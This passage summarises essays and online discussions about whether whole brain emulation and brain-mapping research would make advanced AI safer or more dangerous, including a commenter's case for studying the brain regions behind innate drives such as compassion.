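Others hope that a crash programme could produce emulations sooner. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion in which Sandberg took part, identifies labelling the proteins in neurons' membranes as the main technical obstacle. Years of work on AI safety would also require emulations to learn, which weakens a standard argument for leaving out slower molecular processes. The argument is that people can react too quickly for those processes to be essential to thought, which may be true of a single reaction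 but not of learning.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also says that it might be worth racing to finish an emulation if a company such as Flourish had already discovered the brain's most powerful algorithms but not yet turned them into dangerous AI. The emulation project would then have few important algorithms left to reveal.

Some supporters find a world of emulations attractive in itself. In *A world of competing human emulations*, a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one participant warned that uploading would allow greater differences in power than ever before, and that such differences have historically led to abuse. The reply was that people would put a huge amount of intellectual work into planning once uploading looked practical. That assumes planners would have enough warning, which is doubtful if adding the last missing part of the functional model could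 turn a useless emulation into a working one.

The most practical reply is that mapping the brain could make AI safer even without a human emulation. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an advocate of brain mapping distinguishes the cortex, which he thinks runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, from the deeper regions that produce innate drives such as compassion. Publishing the learning algorithm could help people build dangerous AI, but understanding the drives might help them build AI that cares about others. AI developers would be unlikely to work out how the drives function on their own, because they don't need that knowledge to make AI capable.

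He estimates that the deeper regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that scientists characterise about ten a year. At that pace, characterising them all would take several centuries. A complete wiring map could show which groups to study first, though it would not identify the source of compassion.

The essay's author does not know whether a project that only mapped brains would help make AI more capable. The author thinks the commenter's separate work on designing goals for AI is probably safe, but doubts that it would solve the hardest problems, such as keeping an AI's values stable as it changes itself. The author wants to delay advanced AI for as long as possible and distrusts research that might bring it closer, partly because earlier safety work has brought it closer. But the commenter thinks a permanent delay is extremely unlikely, and would accept a small risk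 of speeding up AI to improve the chance of making it safe.
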